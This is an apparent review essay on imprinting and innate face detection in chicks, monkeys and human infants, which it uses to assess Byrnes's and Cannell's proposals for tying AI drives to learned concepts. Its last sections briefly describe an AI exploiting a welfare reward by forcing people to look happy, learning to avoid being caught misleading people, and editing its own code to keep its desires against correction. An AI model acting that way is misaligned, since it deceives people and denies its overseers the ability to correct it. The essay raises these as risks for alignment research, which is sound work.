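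A small bias in each bird is enough to produce this. Suppose an isolate sings a syllable lasting 300 milliseconds, the species norm is 100, and each pupil closes half the remaining gap. The next three generations would sing syllables of 200, 150 and 125 milliseconds. Each would sound fairly close to its tutor's, but the last would be much closer to normal song than to the isolate's.

The one-to-one pairs matter because those pupils had no other male to copy. Young birds in the colony might have selected the more normal songs around them, but this can't explain the same result in the chambers. CCNY (2009) presents the experiment as evidence that genes play a role in the development of culture.

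McGill University's *Do birdsong and human speech share biological roots?* describes a 2017 experiment in which Logan James and Jon Sakata removed the tutor's own biases in a different way. They taught young males synthetic songs made from five common types of zebra finch syllable in random order. Each type appeared equally often, so nothing in the songs would lead the birds to prefer one order to another.

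The birds nevertheless developed similar patterns, tending to put a long, low-pitched sound at the end of the song and short, high-pitched sounds in the middle, as wild zebra finches do. (Sexton notes in *Do humans and birds learn speech the same way?* that speech and music often end in a similar way.) Since the model songs had no consistent order, the birds must have supplied this one themselves.

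The bias could enter at several stages. A bird might memorise some sequences better than others, find them easier to sing, or evaluate them more favourably. Dopamine levels during practice could help distinguish these explanations. If the bird's memory is already biased, dopamine should increase as its song moves away from the tutor's and towards the species' usual pattern. If the bias comes from the muscles or breathing, the bird should sing that pattern even without extra dopamine for it.

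Experience can override much of this bias, whatever its cause. Zebra finch song is normally rich in harmonics, but *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* reports that a zebra finch raised in a strawberry finch's nest will accurately copy that species' purer, whistle-like song.

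## Where the innate guidance sits: faces in chicks, monkeys and human newborns

Unlearned biases guide learning in both chicks and songbirds, and these biases must have a physical basis in the brain. Byrnes divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems. His account predicts that the pallium and its mammalian counterpart, the cortex, start without useful content, so an unlearned preference has to come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem. Faces are a good test of this prediction because researchers have looked for an unlearned response to them in chicks, monkeys and human babies.

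### Conspec and Conlern

Mark Johnson, who ran the stuffed-hen experiments with Gabriel Horn, helped extend the idea of two separate processes from chicks to human infants. In *The two-process theory of face processing*, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) explain the original proposal that one brain system turns a newly hatched chick towards hen-like objects and a second, in the IMM, learns about whatever the chick attends to. They think the first system probably depends on the optic tectum.

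Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed a similar arrangement for human faces. In their theory, babies are born with Conspec, which contains information about the rough structure of a face and makes them look at face-like patterns. Conlern is a separate mechanism that learns what other people look like and does not affect where a baby looks until about two months of age. They placed Conspec in structures beneath the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, and Conlern in developing circuits in the cortex.

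Conspec could help Conlern without passing it any information. The chick's predisposition might affect what the IMM learns by filtering what reaches it, or just by turning the chick towards hens. Johnson and his colleagues favour the second explanation, and a strict filter would also make it hard to explain why chicks imprint on red boxes. Similarly, a baby whose eyes follow faces would give its cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

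Morton and Johnson were trying to resolve a conflict in the evidence. In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that newborns with a median age of nine minutes followed a moving schematic face further than a scrambled one. Other researchers found that infants showed no preference for faces at one month but did at two months. An ability that grew steadily, whether through learning or maturation, should not be present at birth, disappear by one month and return at two.

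Johnson, Morton and others first repeated the newborn experiment with 24 babies with an average age of 37 minutes. An experimenter held each baby on her lap and slowly moved a head-shaped board in an arc around the baby's face. The board showed a face, the same features scrambled, or nothing. She shuffled the boards and saw only their identical backs, so she could not have favoured the face.

On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank board through 21. All these differences were significant, but having features made more difference than having them in the right places.

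An earlier replication by Maurer and Young had only partly succeeded. The newborns followed a face further than a severely scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one. Morton and Johnson point out that the moderately scrambled version still had eyes and eyebrows on both sides, so it may have looked enough like a face to trigger a crude detector.

The researchers showed older infants still pictures and measured how long each baby looked. Fourteen five-week-olds looked about equally at a face and three altered versions. Fifteen ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and most of the fifteen 19-week-olds looked at it least. The five-week-olds' result confirmed the gap at one month, but the newborn task involved following a moving board, which might be a more sensitive measure of the same ability.

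To find out, Morton and Johnson put infants in a slowly rotating chair, so they had to turn their heads and eyes to keep a picture in view. Two-month-olds should track faces further than other patterns if tracking is just a more sensitive measure, but not if Conspec is separate and fades.

According to *Face detection mechanisms*, the newborn bias towards still, schematic faces fades over the first months, and by five months babies are more attracted to moving faces with finer detail. This fits a theory with two mechanisms, but a single mechanism might also change what it responds to. Either way, the timing of the behaviour does not show which part of the brain produces it.

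### What newborns respond to

When experimenters matched patterns for the amount of detail at each scale, the arrangement of features still affected how much newborns looked at them. This weakened the case for the "sensory hypothesis," which holds that newborns, who see only coarse detail, look at faces just because faces are easy for them to see.

A more recent version relies on newborns' limited ability to combine the images from their two eyes. The visual system might amplify dark areas that overlap in the two images, which could make the eyes and mouth stand out. A robot that works this way reproduced some of the newborn results. Johnson and his colleagues accept that this explanation might account for some of the findings but not all.

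Other researchers think newborns have much more than a crude detector, because newborns prefer attractive faces and faces that make eye contact. Johnson and his colleagues reply that a detector for the coarse arrangement of a face could produce these preferences too. Their explanation is simpler, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a crude detector can account for a wide range of results.

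Brain recordings give more direct evidence of where the innate guidance sits. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record from babies one to four days old. The babies' brains responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one, and the researchers estimated that part of this response came from the cortex.

That makes it less likely that newborns process faces only below the cortex. But EEG locates activity only roughly, and the cortex might have been receiving a signal from other structures. The babies had also seen real faces for at least a day. Even the babies in the tracking experiment had been awake among people for half an hour, so very fast learning remains possible.

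Vincent Reid and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2017 by testing fetuses. They shone lights through the mother's abdomen and reported that fetuses in the last trimester turned more often towards three lights arranged like an upright face than towards the same pattern inverted. Anne Scheel and colleagues replied in 2018 that the study had substantial problems in its method and analysis. One clear difficulty is that light scatters as it passes through the body, and the experimenters could not see what pattern reached the fetus's eyes. The result needs an independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

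Chick studies rule out early experience more convincingly, because experimenters can keep chicks from seeing any face before a test. They also provide some evidence about where the innate guidance sits in the brain. Rosa Salva and colleagues reported in 2011 that damage to several areas of the chick forebrain had disrupted visual learning, but no lesion had yet affected the predisposition towards hen-like objects.

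Those lesions help to rule out some sites for the predisposition, but they do not show that it is in the tectum. In adult monkeys, neurons in the superior colliculus and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that handles vision, respond quickly to face-like patterns. But *Face detection mechanisms* notes that they respond about equally to upright and inverted ones. Newborn babies and chicks distinguish between the two, so these neurons may not be the detector that Conspec requires.

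### Monkeys raised without faces

Adult monkeys have "face patches", areas of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects. If genes specified these patches in full, they should develop even in monkeys that have never seen a face. In a 2017 study, Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, scanned their brains with functional MRI, and found that the face patches had not developed.

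In 2008, Yoichi Sugita reported an apparently opposite result. He raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards it could readily tell apart individuals of the species it had seen, but had difficulty with the other species.

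Both results can be true because Arcaro and colleagues looked for specialised areas of cortex, while Sugita measured what monkeys chose to look at. A monkey could have a crude face detector below the cortex and still need to see faces before its cortex becomes specialised for them. The two-process theory predicts this, because Conspec works without experience and Conlern depends on it. Sugita's later training also fits the theory, because the monkeys became better at recognising the kind of face they had seen.

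The scans also cannot rule out a few scattered face-selective neurons in the cortex of the deprived monkeys, because functional MRI measures the combined activity of many cells. Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, point out that an earlier study found face neurons in infant monkeys, though they fired much less than those in adults.

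The behavioural evidence is still disputed. Arcaro and his colleagues found that face-deprived monkeys showed no interest in faces, and took this as evidence that monkeys learn to look at them. *Face detection mechanisms* emphasises that normally reared monkeys in the same study looked at faces before their face patches developed, which suggests that something other than the patches drew their attention to faces.

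Long deprivation might have disrupted normal brain development in Arcaro's monkeys, but Sugita's monkeys also went without faces for many months and kept their preference. Differences in testing or rearing may explain the discrepancy. Testing both groups with the same pictures would have helped.

In 2021, Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone proposed how face patches could develop without innate information about faces. A newborn monkey's cortex already contains a map of the visual field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze. The neurons there already respond well to some simple properties of faces, such as curved shapes, and experience then specialises them for faces.

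In this account, genes influence where the cortex learns about faces without specifying what a face looks like. This could explain why face patches form in similar places in different monkeys, but not why a monkey would look at faces in the first place. *Face detection mechanisms* also asks why the central part of the map would have those properties unless evolution had adapted it to see important things such as faces.

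### Face neurons in the chick's pallium

The strongest challenge to a clean division comes from recordings of single neurons in chicks. Kobylkov and his colleagues recorded from the caudolateral nidopallium (NCL), a part of the pallium that combines information from several senses and contributes to attention and decisions. *Face processing in animal models* compares the NCL to the human prefrontal cortex. In Byrnes's scheme, it belongs to the learning subsystem.

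Six chicks hatched in darkness, and then each lived alone in a lit cage with non-reflective walls. Anyone who handled or fed them wore a full-face mask painted black. On days 3 to 6, the chicks learned to watch a screen that showed an empty head outline. At first they got a mealworm every time, then only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The researchers implanted electrodes on day 7 and recorded between days 8 and 12.

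During the recordings, dark spots appeared inside the outline for half a second. An upright face had two spots for eyes above a third for the beak. The other patterns were an inverted face, three spots in a line, both eyes, each eye alone, and the beak alone. A neuron counted as selective for one of these seven patterns only if its response to that pattern differed from its response to each of the other six for at least a tenth of a second. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers randomly shuffled which pattern each recorded response was paired with and repeated the analysis a thousand times.

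| Pattern for which neurons were selective | Neurons out of 540 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upright face | 43 | 8.0% |
| Beak alone | 39 | 7.2% |
| Inverted face | 33 | 6.1% |
| Three spots in a linear arrangement | 33 | 6.1% |
| Expected by chance | 20 | 3.7% |

In each of the six birds, 6 to 10 per cent of the neurons were face-selective. For 32 of the 43 neurons, the response to the face was at least twice the average response to the other patterns, or at most half of it in the few neurons that the face inhibited.

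Brightness, spatial frequency, symmetry and top-heaviness are unlikely to explain the neurons' selectivity for faces, because the inverted and linear patterns control for them, as in the behavioural experiments with schematic faces. Most of the face-selective neurons also responded less when the researchers shifted the eyes to one side, which fits chicks' lack of interest in such lopsided faces.

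The rewards do not seem to explain the selectivity either. Chicks still occasionally got a mealworm during the recordings, but on a similar share of trials for every pattern (28 to 31 per cent). The feeder opened half a second after the pattern disappeared, at the end of the period the researchers analysed. Face-selective neurons responded about equally to the upright face on rewarded and unrewarded trials.

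The beak neurons make the result harder to interpret. They were almost as common as the face neurons, although they did not respond in the same way to a single spot in the position of an eye. Kobylkov and his colleagues suggest these neurons might be related to the beak's importance as a signal, for example when a hen shows her chicks food. But these chicks had spent a week pecking at food and mealworms, so they might have learned something about small dark objects low in their field of view.

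The researchers found that the number of neurons selective for the inverted pattern, and the number selective for the linear one, only just exceeded chance. But only ten more neurons were selective for the face than for either of those patterns, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The counts are therefore better evidence that NCL neurons distinguish arrangements of spots than that the NCL contains unusually many face neurons.

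Other analyses make the face look more special. The face-selective neurons passed the statistical test by a wider margin than false positives did, which was not true of neurons selective for the other patterns. The researchers also trained a program to use the activity of a chick's neurons to identify which of 11 patterns the chick had seen. Using only the face-selective neurons, the program recognised the upright face 42 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance, partly because of how the researchers had selected those neurons. In a fairer test using all the neurons, the program was right 24 per cent of the time.

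### The amygdala and the septum

Two other parts of the chick brain, the nucleus taeniae and the septum, respond to animal-like objects even when the chick has no experience of them. The nucleus taeniae corresponds mostly to the medial amygdala of mammals. The septum belongs to a network involved in social behaviour in mammals and birds.

Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, showed eight naive chicks a stuffed hen and another eight a scrambled version. They counted cells containing Fos, a marker of recent neural activity. The density of these cells in the nucleus taeniae averaged 877 in chicks that saw the hen and 529 in those that saw the scrambled version (p = 0.025). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they ran, and running was not related to the amount of Fos.

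Activity in the septum did not differ between the two objects in this experiment. In earlier studies by the same group, the septum responded more to a live chick than to a stuffed one rotating stiffly, and also to an artificial object that seemed to move by itself. Activity in the nucleus taeniae did not differ between those kinds of movement. Mayer and his colleagues therefore suggest that the septum responds to how animals move, while the nucleus taeniae responds to what they look like.

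The evidence for the nucleus taeniae is modest. The researchers compared six areas, and its result would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Fos also accumulates too slowly to show which area responded first. An area could contain more Fos because it detected the hen, because it received a signal from another area that did, or because the sight of the hen aroused the chick.

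Both areas still matter for the proposed division, because neither is in the brainstem or hypothalamus, and Byrnes assigns the lateral septum and part of the amygdala to the learning subsystem. The boundary would be in the wrong place if these areas contained innate detectors, but their activity would be consistent with his division if they receive the output of a detector in the brainstem.

### The case for learning from scratch

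In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the chapter before *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output. Such a part isn't a blank slate, because genes can still specify how it learns, how its areas connect, how fast each one learns and when its sensitive periods occur. Arcaro and Livingstone's map of the visual field would count as innate structure of this kind.

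Byrnes thinks that the cortex works this way partly because it handles vision, language, movement and planning with broadly similar circuits, which makes sense if a general learning method receives different inputs and training signals. He also argues that some circuits mix their inputs partly at random. If so, genes cannot specify what an individual output means, and the cells that receive it have to learn how to use it.

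His third reason is that newborn behaviour seems to depend mainly on structures below the cortex, for which he cites Morton and Johnson. This evidence is only partly independent, because they inferred a subcortical Conspec partly from the same idea that the newborn cortex is immature. Byrnes acknowledges that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have to establish that the behaviour is real and unlearned, and which part of the brain controls it.

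Byrnes's main reason for confidence is broader. He has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and he says the explanations keep working. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it is hard for other people to judge how strong a reason it is, because a flexible theory can also fit many facts.

A reader of Byrnes's chapter raises a problem similar to the chick result. Neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, when waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might serve as artificial training data. This could reconcile his theory with neurons that look innate. But if genes can produce activity that reliably teaches the cortex a particular pattern, there is less practical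 difference between learning that pattern and having it built in.

Byrnes also expects minor exceptions, such as a small structure that contains some innate behaviour. Face detectors spread through a large area of the pallium would be a more serious exception. Byrnes argues that genes cannot attach a drive to cells in the learning subsystem because what those cells will represent is unpredictable. Such detectors would weaken this argument, because if genes reliably produced face cells in the pallium, they could also connect those cells to approach behaviour.

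### Three explanations for the face neurons

The NCL gets much of its visual information along a route that starts in the optic tectum, passes through the bird's counterpart of the pulvinar and continues through another visual area of the pallium. A face detector early on this route could make NCL neurons selective for faces even if the NCL itself contained no information about faces. Kobylkov and his colleagues think the NCL is unlikely to be where the chick first detects a face. For about a third of the face-selective neurons, the longest period of selectivity began only after the pattern had disappeared, which suggests that these neurons help to process or act on the information.

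The researchers' other argument for an early detector is weaker. Their program could identify the face from neural activity 30 milliseconds after the face appeared, which suggests very rapid processing. But they had smoothed the activity over roughly 100 milliseconds, which can make a response seem to begin earlier than it did. Elsewhere, they start their analysis at 100 milliseconds to allow for the time visual signals take to reach the NCL.

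Alternatively, the detector might be in the pallium itself. Some neurons in the zebra finch's auditory pallium stay tuned to the timing of its own species' song even when another species raises the bird. Those neurons could get their tuning from elsewhere in the brain, so they do not show that the pallium has innate content. By contrast, the midbrain dopamine neurons that respond to a singing tutor fit Byrnes's division easily, if their response is innate.

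The face neurons might also have become selective through seeing things other than faces. By the time of the recordings, the chicks had spent a week in the light and seen an empty head outline many times. Kobylkov and his colleagues argue that seeing other symmetrical things, such as the corners of a cage, would not explain why neurons distinguish an upright face from an equally symmetrical inverted one. This is a good objection to learning from symmetry, but a general learning system might come to distinguish many arrangements of shapes after a week of seeing. That would also fit the many neurons selective for patterns other than the face.

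The chicks gained further experience during the experiment. For each neuron, the researchers recorded an average of 32 responses to every pattern, and they repeated the recordings at new depths in the brain. A chick recorded in a late session had therefore seen the schematic face many times, though never a real one. It had seen the other patterns about equally often, so exposure alone does not explain a preference for the face. But the later recordings cannot show how neurons respond to a pattern the chick has never seen.

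The evidence weakly favours an inherited signal. Such a signal would explain why chicks can prefer faces soon after hatching, why forebrain lesions left the predisposition towards hens intact, and why the NCL responds to faces in a bird that has never seen one. But it requires a detector that nobody has found. Researchers have not recorded from single neurons below the pallium in face-naive chicks, and *Face detection mechanisms* suggests looking in the amygdala as well as the tectum.

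A better test would keep chicks in darkness until the recording and measure activity in the tectum and the NCL at the same time. The birds could still learn from dozens of presentations, so the researchers would need to block the changes that store memories in the NCL, perhaps with the kind of drug that prevents imprinting when it acts in the IMM. If NCL neurons still distinguished upright from inverted faces, learning in the NCL could not be the reason.

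The next step would be to find where that selectivity comes from. Researchers would have to find face-selective cells earlier in the pathway and silence only those, so that the chick could still see. Silencing the whole tectum would deprive the NCL of much of its visual input. If the NCL stopped distinguishing faces when the face-selective cells were silenced, it must have got the distinction from them, and Byrnes's division would still hold. If the NCL still distinguished faces, and no other input carried the distinction, the innate information would be in the pallium.

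## Proposals for attaching a built-in drive to a learned concept

A chick learns to recognise a particular thing and comes to want to stay near it. Some AI researchers want artificial systems to acquire drives in a similar way, so that a system could come to care about people, for example, without its designers specifying in advance how it will represent them.

### The engineering problem

A designer has to write the drive before training begins, when the system has no concept for the drive to refer to. When the concept appears, it will be an unlabelled pattern of activity somewhere in a very large network, and the designer has no way of knowing where.

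Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, describes this problem in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He wants an artificial system to adopt the goals of the people around it. He expects any capable system to learn what people want, because it needs to predict what they will do. Connecting that knowledge to the system's own motivation is harder, because the relevant neurons could be anywhere among billions and will form only after an unknown period of learning.

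Byrnes finds the same problem in people. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later chapter of his series, last revised in March 2025, he imagines an acquaintance making a remark about politics that implies Byrnes is stupid. The remark hurts, but his genes can't have specified which neurons would represent that acquaintance or that remark. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't fully explain the hurt, because learning needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and something has to compute that signal. Byrnes concedes that his theory might be wrong and that the cortex might not learn from scratch.

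People easily overlook this difficulty when they describe a goal in words. In the comments on *Reward function design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes points out that a reward function has to be code that a computer can run. He says that even mathematical proposals for what an AI should want usually skip finding out which of the AI's learned variables correspond to a human or to a shutdown switch.

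Researchers could instead let the system learn the concept first, then find it and attach the drive by hand. Byrnes explored this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), using "human flourishing" as his example. But researchers who found neurons that seemed to represent human flourishing would have to make sure that the neurons did not instead represent someone saying the words "human flourishing". Imprinting suggests a way for the system to find the concept itself.

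### Byrnes's imprinting sketch

Byrnes's solution uses what he calls a Thought Assessor, a trainable circuit that learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem. According to an essay in Asterisk about his work, an assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps those that help it predict the signal and weakens the rest. Its output always goes to the same place, so genes can connect that output to a drive without specifying what will activate it.

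To explain imprinting, Byrnes gives a gosling an assessor called MOMMY:

1. A simple circuit in the optic tectum responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. It can't be very selective, because goslings will imprint on boots and boxes.
2. From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, this circuit sends MOMMY a teaching signal whenever it responds. MOMMY adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing will produce a high score.
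3. After 16 hours, the steering subsystem permanently stops these updates.
4. From then on, MOMMY's score depends on how closely the scene matches what it learned. The steering subsystem uses the score to reward the gosling for looking at the object and staying near it, and the gosling can also plan how to get back to it.

The circuit in the first step is a proxy detector, a crude built-in detector whose output trains a better one.

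Byrnes presents this as practice in thinking about the algorithms and does not claim that goslings work this way. He considers it plausible but says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to his theory but says his ideas about Thought Assessors still lack biological and algorithmic detail.

One gap in the sketch is that it includes a teaching signal only for high scores, so MOMMY could end up giving everything a high score. MOMMY also has to learn when to give a low score, perhaps by using whatever the gosling sees while the proxy detector is inactive as examples of what is not its mother.

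The basic arrangement resembles Bateson and Horn's computer model of imprinting, but Byrnes adds a separate teaching signal and a time limit.

### Correlation-guided proxy matching

Cannell calls his own, more general proposal "correlation-guided proxy matching". He divides the brain into an "oldbrain", which is roughly Byrnes's steering subsystem, and a "newbrain" that learns. The oldbrain contains a simple circuit that responds to a rough version of some concept. As the newbrain learns, one of its own circuits starts to respond at about the same times. The oldbrain uses this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect the drive to it. The learned circuit then takes over from the simple one, and any further improvement in it also improves the drive.

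The proxy detector only has to be accurate enough to pick out the right learned circuit. Cannell's example is a newborn baby's face detector, which he thinks is little more than a detector for smiley faces. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes the face detector as responding to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and says proxy matching is "very much on the right track".

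Cannell thinks many other drives develop this way. Loud noises and large, fast movements could provide the proxy for fear, and simple detectors for human shapes and symmetry could provide the proxy for sexual attraction. He sees mistakes such as getting angry with inanimate objects or being attracted to pictures as a sign of proxy matching. They fit his proposal, but would also fit other theories in which a drive responds to imperfect cues.

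A learned detector might also serve as the proxy for training another. The essay in Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which infants have a built-in response to one object making another move. This response labels the likely cause as a hand. Once infants can recognise hands, they can learn where people are looking, because people tend to look towards hands.

### How reliable the proxy has to be

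An example with invented numbers shows when a learner can become more accurate than the detector that trains it. Suppose that a chick gets 1,000 views of its surroundings, and half of them are of its mother. The proxy detector responds to 90 per cent of the views of the mother and 10 per cent of the others. Those false alarms might be random, or they might all come from boots:

| What the chick sees | Views | Responses if errors are random | Responses if all false alarms are boots |
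|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 500 | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Boots | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 (100%) |
| Everything else | 450 | 45 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

If the errors are random, the detector responds to the mother 90 per cent of the time and to anything else 10 per cent of the time. By learning to give a high score only to things that usually trigger the detector, the learner can recognise the mother every time, even though the detector that trained it is sometimes wrong.

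If all the false alarms come from boots, the learner will give boots a higher score than the mother. More experience would only strengthen this error, because the teaching signal doesn't distinguish a boot from a mother.

Cannell's version could avoid this mistake if it attached the drive to the single concept that best matched the detector. In the boot example, the detector's responses correlate at 0.80 with the mother's presence and at only 0.23 with the presence of boots. But if the chick had a broader concept that covered both, such as "large thing that moves", the correlation would be 0.90 and the drive would attach to that concept instead. This could easily happen early in life, when a chick has not yet learned to make fine distinctions.

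How often the mother appears also matters. If only 100 of the 1,000 views were of her, the detector would respond to her 90 times and to other things 90 times. A learner that compared how often each thing triggered the detector could still identify her, but one that learned only from views that triggered it would get as many wrong examples as right ones.

Real detectors are unlikely to make random errors. A detector for three dark blobs will make the same mistake every time a similar pattern appears. A second proxy with different weaknesses would help, since a boot might look like a hen but won't call like one. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes suggests that people's built-in detector for other people combines faces, voices and certain kinds of touch.

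### Comparison with real chicks

Some findings in chicks fit Byrnes's sketch well. The predisposition towards hens survives the loss of the IMM, as expected if a built-in detector and a learned one are separate. If Horn was right that older chicks mainly struggle to link a new memory to approach, MOMMY would have stopped learning while the rest of the learning subsystem continued to learn.

The window of 13 to 16 hours is much too short for chicks, which can imprint for days. A longer window would fix that, but the thyroid hormone experiments suggest that the brain can also turn learning back on after the window closes.

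If MOMMY permanently stopped updating, that also wouldn't explain why chicks can switch to a second object after spending several days with it. If MOMMY kept learning, that would explain the switch, but not why some chicks later return to the first object. Their return seems to require two memories that compete to control the chick's behaviour, as Bateson proposed.

Chicks that have imprinted on a red box also drift towards a stuffed hen without any further training. The built-in preference must therefore affect approach directly, even after the chick has learned about the box. Byrnes allows for this by suggesting that the tectum's detector might continue to play a part. This direct effect is harder to reconcile with Cannell's proposal if the learned detector takes over completely.

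The preference for hens often develops after a chick has imprinted, so it can't always train the learned detector. Some other proxy, perhaps for movement or colour, would have to explain why the chick learned about a red box.

It is also unclear whether chicks have a teaching signal of the kind Byrnes describes. The predisposition may help just by turning a chick towards hens, as Mark Johnson and his colleagues think. Miura and Matsushima found that chicks learn more from a walking display than from a stationary one, but this does not settle the question, because the movement may only have held the chicks' attention.

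### Concepts that keep changing

MOMMY stops learning, but the parts of the brain that supply its inputs keep learning. This may not matter much for a gosling, because its mother looks much the same from week to week, but it could matter much more for an artificial system whose drive depends on an abstract concept. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a concept as a bundle of associations that change as the system learns, and compares basing a motivation on one to building on "shifting sand". A powerful AI might consider an action that fits some of what people mean by "human flourishing" but conflicts with the rest.

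Cannell sees the same process as an advantage, because a drive attached to a learned concept improves as the concept does. This argument is reasonable when there is a fact for the system to learn, such as whether a particular bird is the mother. It is less reassuring for a concept like human flourishing, because new knowledge could change which situations the concept covers without bringing it closer to what the designer meant.

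Byrnes argues that people can judge an unfamiliar moral question by thinking about it and seeing how they feel, which draws on their innate social drives, and that an AI without such drives could not do this. A critic in the essay's comments argues that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions acquired in training. The critic also thinks that much of human morality comes from culture, since for most of history people accepted slavery even when they saw the suffering it caused.

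Byrnes anticipated part of this reply. He says that asking a language model about a strange future is not a real test, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This is a fair objection, but it does not show that a model would fail a harder test. The critic's point about slavery also counts against relying on innate drives alone, since those drives did not lead most people to the moral conclusions that are now widespread.

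### Learning from its own predictions

If a designer lets the assessor keep learning, it might start to train itself. Byrnes thinks many innate reactions have a learned predictor that can also trigger them. He calls this ["defer-to-predictor mode"](). Someone whose heart races at the thought of a spider may take this as confirmation that spiders are dangerous. Even thousands of encounters with harmless spiders might not correct the prediction, and correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

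Something similar could happen to MOMMY if its own high scores counted as sightings of the mother. An object that looked a little like her would become a new example of her, and then things that looked a little like that object would score higher too. Stopping the updates would prevent this but preserve any existing mistakes. Another solution is to keep updating MOMMY, but only with teaching signals from the proxy detector, whose mistakes would then continue to affect what MOMMY learns.

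### Unusual experience and human welfare

Both proposals depend on the young animal or system having the right early experience. Cannell acknowledges this, and gives imprinting as an example of what goes wrong when early life differs too much from what evolution prepared the animal for. He answers that designers can control what a young AI experiences, and proposes raising AIs in a "simbox", a closed simulated world where researchers can test many designs before using any outside it.

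Testing in simulation would help to avoid obvious mistakes, but a simulation will always differ from the real world. In the comments on *Reward function design: a starter pack*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for humans. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he also considers an AI that cares about too many things and might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears instead of people.

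A greater difficulty is that a detector for people would not measure how well they are doing. Nobody has a proxy for human welfare that a computer can calculate and a capable AI could not exploit. Byrnes challenges readers to write a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and promises to explain how the AI could exploit it. For example, if the function rewarded signs of happiness, the AI could force people to show them.

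Cannell suggests two ways to obtain a proxy. One is to copy the cues that people use to read each other's emotions, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, though he thinks this would be complicated. The other is to train some early AIs in a simulation, find the circuits that represent what others want, and build those circuits into later AIs as the proxy. Evolution could not do this, because animals can't pass learned circuits to their young. Researchers would first have to identify the right circuits, which is the same problem the proxy was meant to solve, but they could work on it in a contained system before building a more powerful one.

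Cannell would also simplify the target by having the AI promote people's "empowerment", meaning their ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, rather than learn exactly what they value. Byrnes argues in response that the brain can't realistically calculate even its own empowerment, so innate drives only approximate it, and that such approximations tend to fail in new environments. An artificial proxy for other people's empowerment could have the same weakness.

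Byrnes instead proposes that people detect each other's feelings through a ["transient empathetic simulation"](). Seeing someone get punched in the stomach activates some of the same concepts as getting punched, so an assessor that has learned to predict cringing also responds, though weakly. This response would give the steering subsystem information about another person's feelings without a built-in detector for each one. He develops the idea into a fuller hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

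Byrnes points out that a signal of what someone else feels could produce envy or pleasure at a rival's suffering instead of kindness, so the steering subsystem also needs rules for how to respond. In his 2026 notes, he worries that an AI whose only drive is to give other people pleasure might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin.

### How long to keep the window open

Evolution determined how long a chick can imprint, but the designer of an artificial system has to choose the length of any similar period. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats this choice as a trade-off. In the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind, one process learns about the world and another adjusts the system's desires to fit its reward function. The longer the second process continues, the more closely the desires will match the reward function, including its mistakes, a problem Byrnes calls over-sculpting.

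Stopping the correction of a system's desires too early causes under-sculpting. The desires then depend more on what the system happened to learn first, and it has to apply them to new situations without further correction.

There may be no good time to stop. Stopping early would work if the system learned the intended goal first and the mistakes in the reward function later, but Byrnes thinks the order could be reversed. An AI might learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people's annoyance at catching it would be an immediate signal.

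Byrnes therefore favours allowing updates only in certain situations. In his account of human compassion, a learned detector for other people updates only when built-in cues indicate that someone is there. It can still respond when a person is merely thinking about someone, but it does not update then.

*Reward function design: a starter pack* uses the example of a spider to explain why this matters. A built-in detector can respond to a visible spider, but not to one that a person can't see but knows is nearby. If the brain kept learning from the detector after the person closed their eyes, it would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Similarly, a chick whose mother has gone behind a bush needs MOMMY to respond to the thought of her. An update at that moment would teach MOMMY to stop responding.

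But if MOMMY learns only when the proxy detector responds, it again lacks examples of things that are not the mother. A designer might solve this by also letting MOMMY update when the system is looking directly at something that does not trigger the detector, but not when the system is only thinking.

Cannell's proposal has a different timing problem. His AI would start out motivated by curiosity and a drive to increase its own options, and become altruistic once it had learned enough about other people. If the change came too soon, the AI might not understand people well enough to help them, and its learning could suffer. If it came too late, the AI might already be powerful and selfish.

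The system might also end the critical period itself, as an imprinted chick may do by avoiding unfamiliar objects. Byrnes gives the example of people avoiding cigarettes so as not to become addicted, and expects a capable AI to protect its existing desires in a similar way, perhaps by changing its own code. This would be useful if the AI already had the desires its designers intended, but otherwise it would prevent them from correcting the AI.

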